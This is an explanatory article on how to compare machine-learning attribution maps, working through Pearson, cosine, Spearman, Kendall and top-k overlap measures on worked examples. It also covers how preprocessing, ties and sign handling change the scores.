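# Measuring the similarity of attribution maps with correlation and rank overlap, and training on it

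## What attribution maps are and why they are compared

An attribution map scores the influence of each input feature on one output of a machine-learning model, for one particular input. If the input is a photograph, the features are usually pixels, and people view the map as a heat map over the picture. If it is a loan application, the features are entries such as income and credit history. Many researchers call the map a "saliency map", and the procedure that produces it is an attribution method. A neural network has too many parameters for anyone to work out from them why it made a prediction, so engineers and doctors use the maps as a summary of what the prediction was based on.

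The usual measure of similarity between two attribution maps is a single number. It may be a correlation between the scores (Pearson correlation or the closely related cosine similarity), a correlation between the maps' rankings of the features (Spearman's or Kendall's), or the share of the k highest-scoring features that the maps have in common (top-k overlap). These numbers can differ greatly for the same pair of maps.

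### From a model to a map

The simplest method is to differentiate. Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that a network assigns to class $c$ on input $x$. The plain gradient map is

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is how fast the class score changes when one nudges feature $i$ and leaves the others alone. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight plainly measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient.

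The gradient runs into trouble where the network's output has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say, to represent the absence of any signal) to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

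$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the model output under study. In the toy example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2, the distance is 2, and the score is 1, which is exactly the change in the output. This holds in general: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line usually comes within 5% of the integral.

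LIME and SHAP are two other common methods. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), switches off random subsets of the features, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model that gives most weight to the samples nearest the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), scores a feature by how much the model's expected output changes when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

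These methods measure different things, even on a linear model, so their maps can disagree without either being wrong. For $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the plain gradient returns $w_i$ and Integrated Gradients returns $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'$ is the baseline. A feature with a large weight whose value equals its baseline therefore gets a high score in the gradient map and zero in the Integrated Gradients map.

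### Four comparisons that need a similarity score

Attribution maps can be compared for one model on two nearly identical inputs. If a doctor can't tell two scans apart and the model gives both the same label, their maps should presumably look alike too. Researchers call this attributional robustness. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested it on 512 correctly classified photographs from the standard image collection ImageNet. They randomly shifted every pixel up or down by a small fixed amount (8 on their scale), which left the predicted labels unchanged. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Perturbations they designed to alter the map changed it far more. The researchers note that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the sensitivity itself changes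 sharply between them.

SHAP can give different maps for the same input because practical versions of it rely on random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measures this variation by comparing five runs on each instance. It would be unreasonable to expect two methods to agree more closely than repeated runs of one of them do.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainability tools at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. 24 of the 25 considered the raw scores of different methods not comparable, since LIME returns coefficients of a linear model while SHAP values have to add up to a probability. Instead, 21 checked whether the top features matched, 19 whether the signs matched, and 18 whether the top features came in the same order.

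*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if the methods share the same baseline, the same way of perturbing the input and the same underlying quantity to divide among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. A Shapley-style average over orderings gives each variable 1/2. A similarity score between these two maps reflects the methods' different definitions and very little about the model. The argument seems right, but a practitioner with two lists of top features must still act on one. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule for choosing, such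 as using a favourite method, or not knowing how to choose.

When the maps come from two different models, researchers often hope for a low similarity score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from a trained network to maps from the same architecture with randomized weights. It also compared maps from networks trained on true labels to maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same after such changes can't reflect what the network learned. Randomizing the weights barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass.

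An attribution map can be compared with a human reference. A person marks the region that ought to matter, and the researcher checks whether the map falls there. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) scores the maps of brain-scan models against masks of the anatomical region where the target measurement originates. A poor match is hard to interpret because the map may misrepresent the model, or the model may rely on something outside the marked region. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlights pixels on the leaf, which may well have helped the network.

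### One pair of maps, seven scores

Suppose a model has six input features and two maps give them these scores:

A = (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02)

B = (0.30, 0.50, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10)

The first two features account for 80% of the total in both maps, but the one with the higher score differs between the maps. The other four features form the tail, with scores near zero, and B ranks them in the reverse order of A.

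| Measure | Value for A and B |
| --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.37 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.07 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 2/3 |

So one can accurately describe these maps as nearly identical, almost unrelated in order, or having no top feature in common, depending on the measure. The measures also have different ranges, 0 to 1 for overlap and -1 to 1 for the correlations, so equal values wouldn't mean equal similarity.

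Similarity measures also differ on real maps. In *The Generalizability of Explanations*, Tan (2023) trained a network to predict LIME maps of handwritten digits from the digits, then compared the predicted maps with the actual ones. With 30 LIME samples per map, Pearson correlation was 0.35 and Spearman correlation was 0.23, while the maps shared 45% of their top quarter of pixels (chance would give 25%). *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the random-weights test on an image model and finds that rank correlation falls more steeply than Pearson correlation when the final classification layer is randomized. A reader who saw only the Pearson curve would think the maps depended less on that layer.

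### Choices made before any score

Much can happen to a map before anyone compares it with another.

The choice with the largest effect is probably whether to keep the signs. Taking absolute values keeps the size of each feature's effect but discards whether it raised or lowered the output. If the second score in B were -0.50, the absolute maps would be unchanged, with a Pearson correlation of 0.75, but with signs kept, Pearson would drop to 0.03 and Spearman's rho to -0.14. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar difference on real images. When they randomized a network from the top layer down, the Spearman correlation between signed Integrated Gradients maps fell to zero almost at once, but it stayed high for absolute maps. The outline of the bird in the picture was still visible in the map, but the signs had been scrambled. Taking absolute values can also lower the correlation. *Validating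 the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) maps scores from a standard electrocardiogram onto a 3D reconstruction of the heart's activity, and taking absolute values there pushed the rank correlation below zero, to -0.07. A third option is to keep only positive scores. The benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) does this because some of its methods produce no others. All the negative features then tie at zero, however strongly they opposed the prediction.

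A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so its gradient does too, but an attribution map needs one score per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value. Summing is also common, but it lets opposite signs cancel. A pixel with channel scores (0.4, -0.4, 0.1) gets 0.4 under the maximum and 0.1 under the sum, which can move it from among the highest-ranked pixels to among the low-ranked ones. Summing can cause the same cancellation in text, where a model represents each word by a long vector. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, sum the scores along that vector, and they think cancellation is part of why their text maps changed so thoroughly under random weights when their image maps did not.

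Normalization has fairly little effect on the measures in the table. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each absolute map by its sum, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) divides by the largest absolute value. Neither changes any of the seven scores, because both divide by a positive number. Such division would change a plain distance between the maps, and it discards the total that Integrated Gradients scores are supposed to add up to. Min-max scaling, which *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applies after taking absolute values, also subtracts the smallest score, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. This leaves Pearson correlation and the ranks unchanged but lowers the cosine similarity of A and B from 0.87 to 0.85. Capping the highest scores has a larger effect. If everything above the 99th percentile is set to the same value, the top 1% of features are tied, and a top-k overlap with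 a small k depends on how the software breaks ties.

The last of these choices is resolution. LIME usually scores superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of an image network, produces a coarse grid that one can enlarge to the size of the image, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes. Small displacements affect the similarity of coarse maps less. Merging the six features into neighbouring pairs turns A into (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and B into (0.80, 0.05, 0.15). Pearson correlation rises from 0.75 to 0.97, Spearman's from 0.37 to 0.50, and top-1 overlap from 0 to 1, although the model hasn't changed. Krishna and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP on superpixels, against 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image) on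 single pixels. Those are different pairs of methods, so resolution can't explain the whole gap, but I wouldn't compare the two numbers without taking it into account.

### Similarity as a training target

Some researchers include the similarity score in the training objective, so that the model learns to produce maps that agree. One aim is to make the maps stable, so *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) penalizes the largest change in the map that a tiny perturbation of the input can cause. The framework can also use a reference map as the target if the dataset includes one.

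Another reason to compare maps is to encourage agreement between attribution methods. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, penalize a model when its plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps differ. They concede that such agreement doesn't make a model inherently more interpretable, but argue that it makes a practitioner's choice of method matter less.

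This kind of training improves whichever measure the researcher put in the objective. A model that reaches a Pearson correlation of 0.75 could still produce maps like A and B, whose most important features differ.

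## Pearson correlation and cosine similarity between two maps

Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores in one map follow a straight-line function of the scores in the other. Take maps $a$ and $b$ over the same $n$ features, with average scores $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. Write $\tilde a_i = a_i - \bar a$ and $\tilde b_i = b_i - \bar b$ for each feature's difference from the average. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_i \tilde b_i}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i \tilde a_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i \tilde b_i^2\right)}}.$$

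Cosine similarity is the same formula with the original scores in place of the differences:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Subtracting the averages looks like a detail, but it accounts for every difference between the two measures.

### The calculation for A and B

The six-feature maps were A = (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) and B = (0.30, 0.50, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10). Each sums to 1, so each has a mean of 0.1667.

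| Feature | A minus its average | B minus its average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.1333 | 0.0444 |
| 2 | 0.1333 | 0.3333 | 0.0444 |
| 3 | -0.0667 | -0.1467 | 0.0098 |
| 4 | -0.1167 | -0.1367 | 0.0159 |
| 5 | -0.1367 | -0.1167 | 0.0159 |
| 6 | -0.1467 | -0.0667 | 0.0098 |

The products add up to 0.1403. The squares add up to 0.1871 in each column, because B has the same scores as A in a different order. So r = 0.1403 / 0.1871 = 0.75. If we don't subtract the averages, the same steps give the cosine similarity, 0.3070 / 0.3538 = 0.87.

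Features 3 to 6 contribute more than a third of the 0.1403, even though B ranks them in the reverse order of A. A feature raises r whenever its scores in the two maps are both above average or both below average, and in a map with a few large scores, nearly all the other scores are below average.

### Shifting and rescaling

Replacing every score $a_i$ with $\alpha a_i + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is positive, leaves r unchanged. The average becomes $\alpha \bar a + \beta$, so $\beta$ cancels out of every difference from the average, and each difference is multiplied by $\alpha$. That factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of r, so it cancels too. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the sign of r. Cosine similarity is also unchanged by positive rescaling, but shifting the scores can change it. Adding 1 to every score in A and B leaves r at 0.75 but raises the cosine from 0.87 to 0.99.

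There is also a geometric way to see this. Subtract the average from each map, divide by the length of the result, and call the two unit-length vectors $u$ and $v$. Then $r = u \cdot v$, and

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2(1-r).$$

For A and B this squared distance is 0.50. It is 0 when r = 1 and 4 when r = -1. So raising r is the same as shrinking the squared distance between the maps after each is centred and scaled to unit length. The identity also holds for cosine similarity, without the centring. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) uses both the cosine and the distance between unit-length maps to compare a network's maps before and after compression. For any single pair of maps, the cosine determines the distance and vice versa.

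This invariance is useful because attribution methods don't share a scale. Integrated Gradients scores add up to a change in the model's output, while a plain gradient map has no fixed total. A measure such as mean squared error would count this difference as disagreement, so Schwarzschild and colleagues prefer correlation for comparing methods.

Implementing the measure from Schwarzschild and colleagues exactly as printed would give A a correlation of 0.53 with itself, because the formula subtracts the averages in the numerator but divides by the lengths of the original maps. The formula is probably misprinted, since they report r = 1 for one of their own example pairs.

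### A few large scores can decide r

Reversing the tail of A below its top two features gives r = 0.96, while swapping only the top two gives 0.79. Spearman's rho is instead lower for the reversed tail (0.43) than for the swap (0.94). In r, each feature counts in proportion to how far its scores lie from the average, so an error among the large scores lowers r far more than an error among the small ones.

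The effect is stronger in bigger and sparser maps. For example, two maps might each have 1,000 features, with a score of 1 for feature 1 and independent random scores between 0 and 0.01 for the other 999. Then r is about 0.99, although only feature 1 has the same score in both maps. If the large score in the second map moves to feature 2, r drops to about 0. On an image, that could be a shift of one pixel, which is too small to see.

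A Pearson correlation (r) near 0 can mean that two sparse maps highlight entirely different places. If each map marks a different 1% of the pixels, with equal scores on the marked pixels and zero elsewhere, r is -0.01, the lowest value possible for such maps. *Challenging the Black Box* (2024), a comparison of attribution methods on farm and forest images, and *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) both describe r = 0 as "intuitively random noise" and r = -1 as an inverted map, but neither map in this example is noise. r is also not a proportion, so when *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* gives the similarity of maps on ConvNeXt-tiny, an image network, as 22%, that doesn't mean that 22% of the highlighted pixels coincide.

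A low r also doesn't show which map has the extra highlights. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) makes this point about a related kind of saliency map, one that predicts where people will look in a picture. If such a map has a low r with eye-tracking data, you can't tell from r whether the map marked places people ignored or missed places where they looked.

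Large areas that both maps leave empty raise r. Suppose two maps have unrelated scores, uniformly random between 0 and 1, so that r is about 0. If both maps also share a region of zeros as large as the area with random scores, r over the whole image is 0.60. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) reports this effect in maps of where a microscope image is usable, rather than in attribution maps. Four runs of the same image analysis all excluded a band at the top of the image. The correlation between their maps was high over the full image but near zero without the excluded pixels. Padding around a photograph or the black background of a medical scan could also raise r between attribution maps, so it is worth computing r with and without such regions.

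### Signed maps

When a map has both positive and negative scores, r depends on the signs, which may seem odd to people who care only about which features matter. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a pair of maps with identical magnitudes and r = -0.83. They rank features by magnitude, so their Spearman correlation for the same pair is 1.00. At the extreme, a map and its negative have r = -1, even though every feature is equally important in both.

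Whether -0.83 is the wrong answer depends on what the comparison is for. If a high income counts towards a loan in one map and against it in the other, an applicant would call that a serious disagreement, but an engineer who only wants to list the inputs the model uses would not.

Conversely, Schwarzschild and colleagues give a second pair of maps with r = 1 but quite different rankings by magnitude. For example, adding 0.2 to every score in (0.6, 0.2, -0.1, -0.5) gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.1, -0.3), and r = 1 because the scores have only shifted by a constant. Yet the third feature now raises the output instead of lowering it, and the second feature has replaced the fourth among the two largest by magnitude. In a signed map, a score of zero means that a feature has no effect, but r doesn't depend on where zero is. Cosine similarity does, and it is 0.91 here.

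The two measures are often nearly equal on signed maps, because the positive and negative scores roughly cancel, so the mean that Pearson correlation subtracts is close to zero.

### Cosine similarity of unrelated maps

On maps without negative scores, cosine similarity can be high even when the Pearson correlation r is close to 0. If two long maps have independent scores drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average product of corresponding scores is close to 1/4 and the average square is close to 1/3. Chance alone therefore gives a cosine close to (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, while r is close to 0.

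Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, derived the exact link. Let $p$ be the sum of the scores in the first map divided by the map's length as a vector, and let $q$ be the same ratio for the second. For non-negative maps that aren't constant,

$$r = \frac{n}{\sqrt{n-p^2}\,\sqrt{n-q^2}}\left(\cos(a,b) - \frac{pq}{n}\right).$$

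So r is zero when the cosine equals $pq/n$, which is the baseline for judging a cosine. For A and B, this baseline is 0.47, the average cosine with A over many random shuffles of B's scores. A cosine of 0.50 between maps made of these six scores would correspond to r = 0.05.

The cosine that corresponds to r = 0 changes from map to map, so no single threshold works for all of them. It is 0.75 for scores uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but only 0.01 for maps that mark 1% of the pixels equally and score the rest zero. Egghe and Leydesdorff calculated the range for the citation records of 24 researchers, each a list of 279 zeros and ones, and found that r = 0 could correspond to a cosine from 0.07 to 0.22, depending on the pair. When cosines are averaged over images, a set of diffuse maps will therefore score higher than a set of sparse ones even if the agreement in both sets is pure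 chance.

One advantage of cosine similarity, as Egghe and Leydesdorff point out, is that features that score zero in both maps don't affect it. Adding 94 such features to A and B leaves the cosine at 0.87 but raises r from 0.75 to 0.86. As the number of shared zeros grows, r approaches the cosine, so the choice between them matters little for very sparse maps.

The names can also be misleading. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), which compares heatmaps from two models on the same image, lists among its measures cosine similarity and "normalized cross-correlation", which is the same as Pearson correlation.

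### Nearly flat maps

Pearson correlation can be misleading when a map has almost the same score everywhere. The maps (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49) and (0.50, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51) differ by at most 0.02 at any position, and their cosine similarity is 0.9996. But Pearson correlation uses each score's difference from its map's average. These differences are (0, 0.01, 0, -0.01) and (0, -0.01, 0, 0.01), so r = -1.

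Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, treat this as a defect and give it as one of their reasons for preferring the cosine. In an appendix, they compare a map $x$ with two slightly altered copies, $x + \eta$ and $x - \eta$. The numerator of r is the variance of $x$ plus the covariance of $x$ and $\eta$ for the first copy, and the variance minus that covariance for the second. If the variance of $x$ is close to zero, they drop it, which leaves two numerators equal in size and opposite in sign. Two copies very close to $x$ can therefore have correlations with it of opposite sign.

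The argument needs a condition that they don't spell out. Since r doesn't depend on scale, a variance can't be small in any absolute sense. It has to be small compared with the change. Write $s$ and $t$ for the standard deviations of $x$ and $\eta$, and $c$ for the correlation between them. Then

$$r(x, x+\eta) = \frac{s + ct}{\sqrt{s^2 + 2cst + t^2}}.$$

If $t$ is much smaller than $s$, $r$ is close to 1 however flat the map is. If $t$ is much larger, $r$ is close to $c$, which can be anything from -1 to 1. In the four-feature example, lowering the second score of the first map by 0.005 and raising the fourth by 0.005 leaves $r$ at 1. Changes of 0.01 make the map constant, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and $r$ is undefined. With changes of 0.02, $r$ is -1.

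One can also defend -1 as correct. The first map ranks feature 2 as the most important and feature 4 as the least, and the second map reverses them. Kendall's tau, which Wang and Kong use to measure attributional robustness, is -0.83 for this pair by their formula. By that measure, r is more accurate here than the cosine of 0.9996, although the cosine correctly reflects that all four features matter about equally in both maps.

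The value r = -1 is meaningful only if the small differences in scores are real. If the maps come from LIME or a sampling version of SHAP, differences of 0.01 may be only sampling noise, and r would then compare noise with noise. Running the method twice on the same input would reveal this, because r between the two runs would be low. Gradient maps can have the same problem where the network's output is flat and the scores are mostly rounding error. If the differences recur from run to run, r = -1 describes them fairly, and readers should see it together with the spread of the scores.

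### What recent studies do with r

Studies from 2026 mostly use the textbook formula for Pearson correlation (r). *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) computes it pixel by pixel between GPT-4o's risk heatmaps and human gaze heatmaps averaged over viewers, for 33 images. *Category differences in similarity between fixation density maps and psychological potential fields* (2026), a study of how people look at sketches, leaves out the foreground pixels and rescales r to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, 0.5 means no linear relation, so its scores look higher than ordinary correlations.

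The treatment of negative scores varies more, and it can change the result greatly. Suppose two methods return (0.6, 0.2, -0.7, -0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, -0.1, -0.7). Both give the same scores to the features that raise the output, but they differ on which feature lowers it most.

| Treatment of negative scores | Pearson correlation | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep them | 0.60 | 0.60 |
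| Set them to zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Take absolute values | -0.38 | 0.60 |

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) set negative scores to zero because they compare attribution maps with eye-tracking maps, which have no negative values. They then rescale each map, which doesn't change r. The zeroing affects only MambaLRP, the method they use for one of their three types of network, because the other methods return no negative scores. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) describe Grad-CAM maps with both positive and negative values, whereas standard Grad-CAM discards the negative ones. The correlations that two papers report for Grad-CAM maps may therefore not be comparable.

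The results of Stefani and colleagues also show that a single score can miss large differences between datasets, images and measures. On photographs of birds, Grad-CAM maps from a standard image network had an average r of 0.74 with human gaze. On chest X-rays the average was 0.15, with a standard deviation across images of 0.28, so r must have been negative for many X-rays. MambaLRP had r = -0.01 on the X-rays but scored 0.82 on Jensen-Shannon similarity, which treats each map as a probability distribution and is 1 when the two are identical.

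Stefani and colleagues conclude that the MambaLRP maps mark the right regions but don't show how strongly to attend to them. The results also fit other explanations. Two maps that spread their scores evenly over most of the image overlap heavily regardless of where their peaks are. For example, the flat four-feature pair above would have a Jensen-Shannon similarity close to 1 even though r = -1. A few isolated spikes in the MambaLRP maps could also have pulled r towards zero while the rest matched the radiologist's gaze fairly well. Recomputing r after capping the largest scores would help distinguish these explanations.

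Two methods may have a high r because their formulas are similar. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient (the gradient multiplied by the input value) correlated at 0.96 or more in every configuration, while Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient correlated at -0.35 in one of them. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns the same map as Input × Gradient on a linear model, so the two should agree closely on a roughly linear network. The paper cautions that their agreement shows consistency between two related methods and doesn't establish that either is faithful to the model.

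*Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared attribution methods on time series such as heart recordings, using Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and the overlap of the top 10% of features. All three measures gave much the same results, so the choice of measure doesn't always matter. Feature Ablation and Feature Permutation, which both alter one feature at a time, produced very similar maps, while KernelShap, a sampling version of SHAP, produced maps unlike those of any other method.

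## Spearman and Kendall rank correlation between two maps

Rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the features and ignores the scores themselves, which is useful because attribution methods don't share a scale. Spearman's rho depends on how far each feature moves between the two rankings, while Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of features keep the same order. Both range from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

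### The calculation for A and B

Give each feature a rank in each map, with 1 for the highest score, and write $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. If no scores are tied,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

| Feature | Rank in A | Rank in B | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
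| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squares add up to 22, so rho = 1 - 132/210 = 0.37. The formula is a shortcut for the Pearson correlation of the two columns of ranks.

For Kendall's tau, take every pair of features and check whether both maps put the same one first. If they do, the pair is concordant, and otherwise it is discordant. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

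Six features make 15 pairs. The 8 pairs that combine one of the top two features with one from the tail are concordant. The pair of features 1 and 2 is discordant, and so are all 6 pairs within the tail. So tau = (8 - 7)/15 = 0.07.

The share of concordant pairs is (1 + tau)/2, which is 53% here and averages 50% for unrelated rankings. Some papers report this share as "pairwise rank agreement", which looks much higher than a correlation for the same rankings. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a comparison of attribution methods on text summarization, reports a pairwise rank agreement of 0.54 and a Spearman correlation of 0.1 between LIME and attention. These are consistent, since an agreement of 0.54 corresponds to a tau of 0.08.

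Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, present a general formula that makes it easy to see how the three correlations differ:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}^2}}.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ compares features $i$ and $j$ in the first map, and $b_{ij}$ compares them in the second. If the comparison is the difference in scores, the result is Pearson correlation. The difference in ranks gives Spearman's rho, and the sign of the difference alone gives Kendall's tau. Two pairs of features from A and B show what this does to the numerator:

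| Pair of features | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 6 | 0.096 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 and 6 | -0.0005 | -1 | -1 |

Features 5 and 6 both have scores near zero, and the maps disagree about which is higher. This disagreement is negligible in Pearson correlation compared with the agreement on features 1 and 6, but it cancels that agreement completely in Kendall's tau.

### Insensitivity to the size of scores

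Rank correlation stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, while Pearson correlation is unchanged only by shifting or rescaling a map. Squaring every score in A and B lowers r from 0.75 to 0.48 but leaves rho at 0.37 and tau at 0.07. Rank correlation is therefore convenient when two methods exaggerate large scores to different degrees.

Rank correlation is also robust to outliers, and Xu and colleagues recommend it for data in which a tiny fraction of the values are wild errors. This advantage is doubtful for attribution maps, because people usually want the map for its few extreme scores. In the previous section's example, one feature has a score of 1 in both maps, and the other 999 have unrelated scores below 0.01. The maps' r was about 0.99, but their tau is about 0.002, because the important feature is in only 0.2% of the pairs of features.

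### Tied scores

Many maps contain exact ties, most often at zero. The standard treatment for Spearman's rho is to give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy and then compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks, since the shortcut formula is no longer exact. For Kendall's tau there are two common versions. Tau-a keeps the formula above, so a map with ties can't reach 1 even with itself. Tau-b corrects for this by dividing by

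$$\sqrt{(N - T_a)(N - T_b)},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each map.

Setting the tails of A and B to zero leaves (0.50, 0.30, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0.30, 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0), and raises Spearman's rho from 0.37 to 0.92. Of the 15 pairs, 8 are now concordant, 1 is discordant and 6 are tied, so tau-a is 0.47 and tau-b is 0.78. A method that returns exact zeros can therefore get far higher rank correlations than one that returns tiny numbers in the same places.

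Code that ranks features by sorting them can give a badly wrong correlation when features are tied, because many sorting routines leave tied items in storage order. For example, suppose two maps cover the same 100 features, and only the first feature is above zero in one map and only the last in the other. With average ranks for ties, rho is -0.01. With ties left in storage order, rho is 0.94, because the 98 features that are zero in both maps get almost identical ranks.

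Tau-b has a subtler problem when only one of the maps has ties. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used tau-b to compare attention weights with gradient and word-removal scores in text classifiers. Attention weights determine how much each word's internal representation contributes to the network's summary of the text, and many people read them as an attribution map. The team was surprised that the correlation fell as they made the weights sparser, with more exact zeros.

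Some of that fall could come from the coefficient. If one map has distinct non-zero weights for 10 of 100 words and the other map has no ties, tau-b cannot exceed 0.44, even when both maps rank the same ten words first, in the same order. With 50 non-zero weights, the maximum is 0.87. Dividing each tau-b by its maximum would help separate this effect from a real loss of agreement.

### Negative scores and negative correlations

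Ranking by signed value puts the features that most strongly oppose the output at the bottom, below those with no effect, while ranking by magnitude puts them near the top. The maps (0.6, 0.2, -0.7, -0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, -0.1, -0.7) from the previous section have a rho of 0.80 when ranked by signed value and -0.80 when ranked by magnitude. The signed rankings differ only in the order of the last two features, but when ranked by magnitude, the most important feature in each map is the least important in the other.

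The choice between signed and absolute scores needs particular care when one map can't be negative. When attention weights are compared with signed Integrated Gradients scores, a word that counts strongly against the prediction can rank first in one map and last in the other, even though both scores are large in magnitude.

A different practice is to replace negative correlations with zero. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) do this in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* when they measure how far synonym swaps can change an explanation. They argue that negative values make no sense when only the difference between rankings matters, and that they would spuriously lower the average.

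Unrelated rankings have an average rho of zero because their positive and negative values cancel, so clipping negative values to zero raises the average. The rho of two unrelated rankings of $n$ features has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.33 for ten words. After clipping, unrelated ten-word maps average about 0.13, and the average is higher for shorter sentences. Clipping also gives a reversed ranking the same score as an uncorrelated one.

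Sinha and colleagues' main finding was that rank correlation dropped by over 20% when they changed fewer than 10% of the words. Clipping doesn't undermine this, because it can only raise the average similarity, which makes the explanations look more stable. They also discarded the shortest sentences, which is sensible because rho can only be 1 or -1 with two words and has only four possible values with three.

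### The tail

Rank correlation gives the order of two unimportant features as much weight as the order of two important ones. Since most features in a typical map are unimportant, most of the pairs that Kendall's tau counts are between two unimportant features. If 10 of 100 features are important, these make up 81% of the pairs, while fewer than 1% are between two important features.

The table below compares a map of 100 features with three altered versions of itself. The shuffled-tail values are averages over random shuffles.

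| Change to the map | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Top-10 overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle the lower 90 features | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Reverse the order of the top 10 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Move the top 10 to the bottom | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0 |

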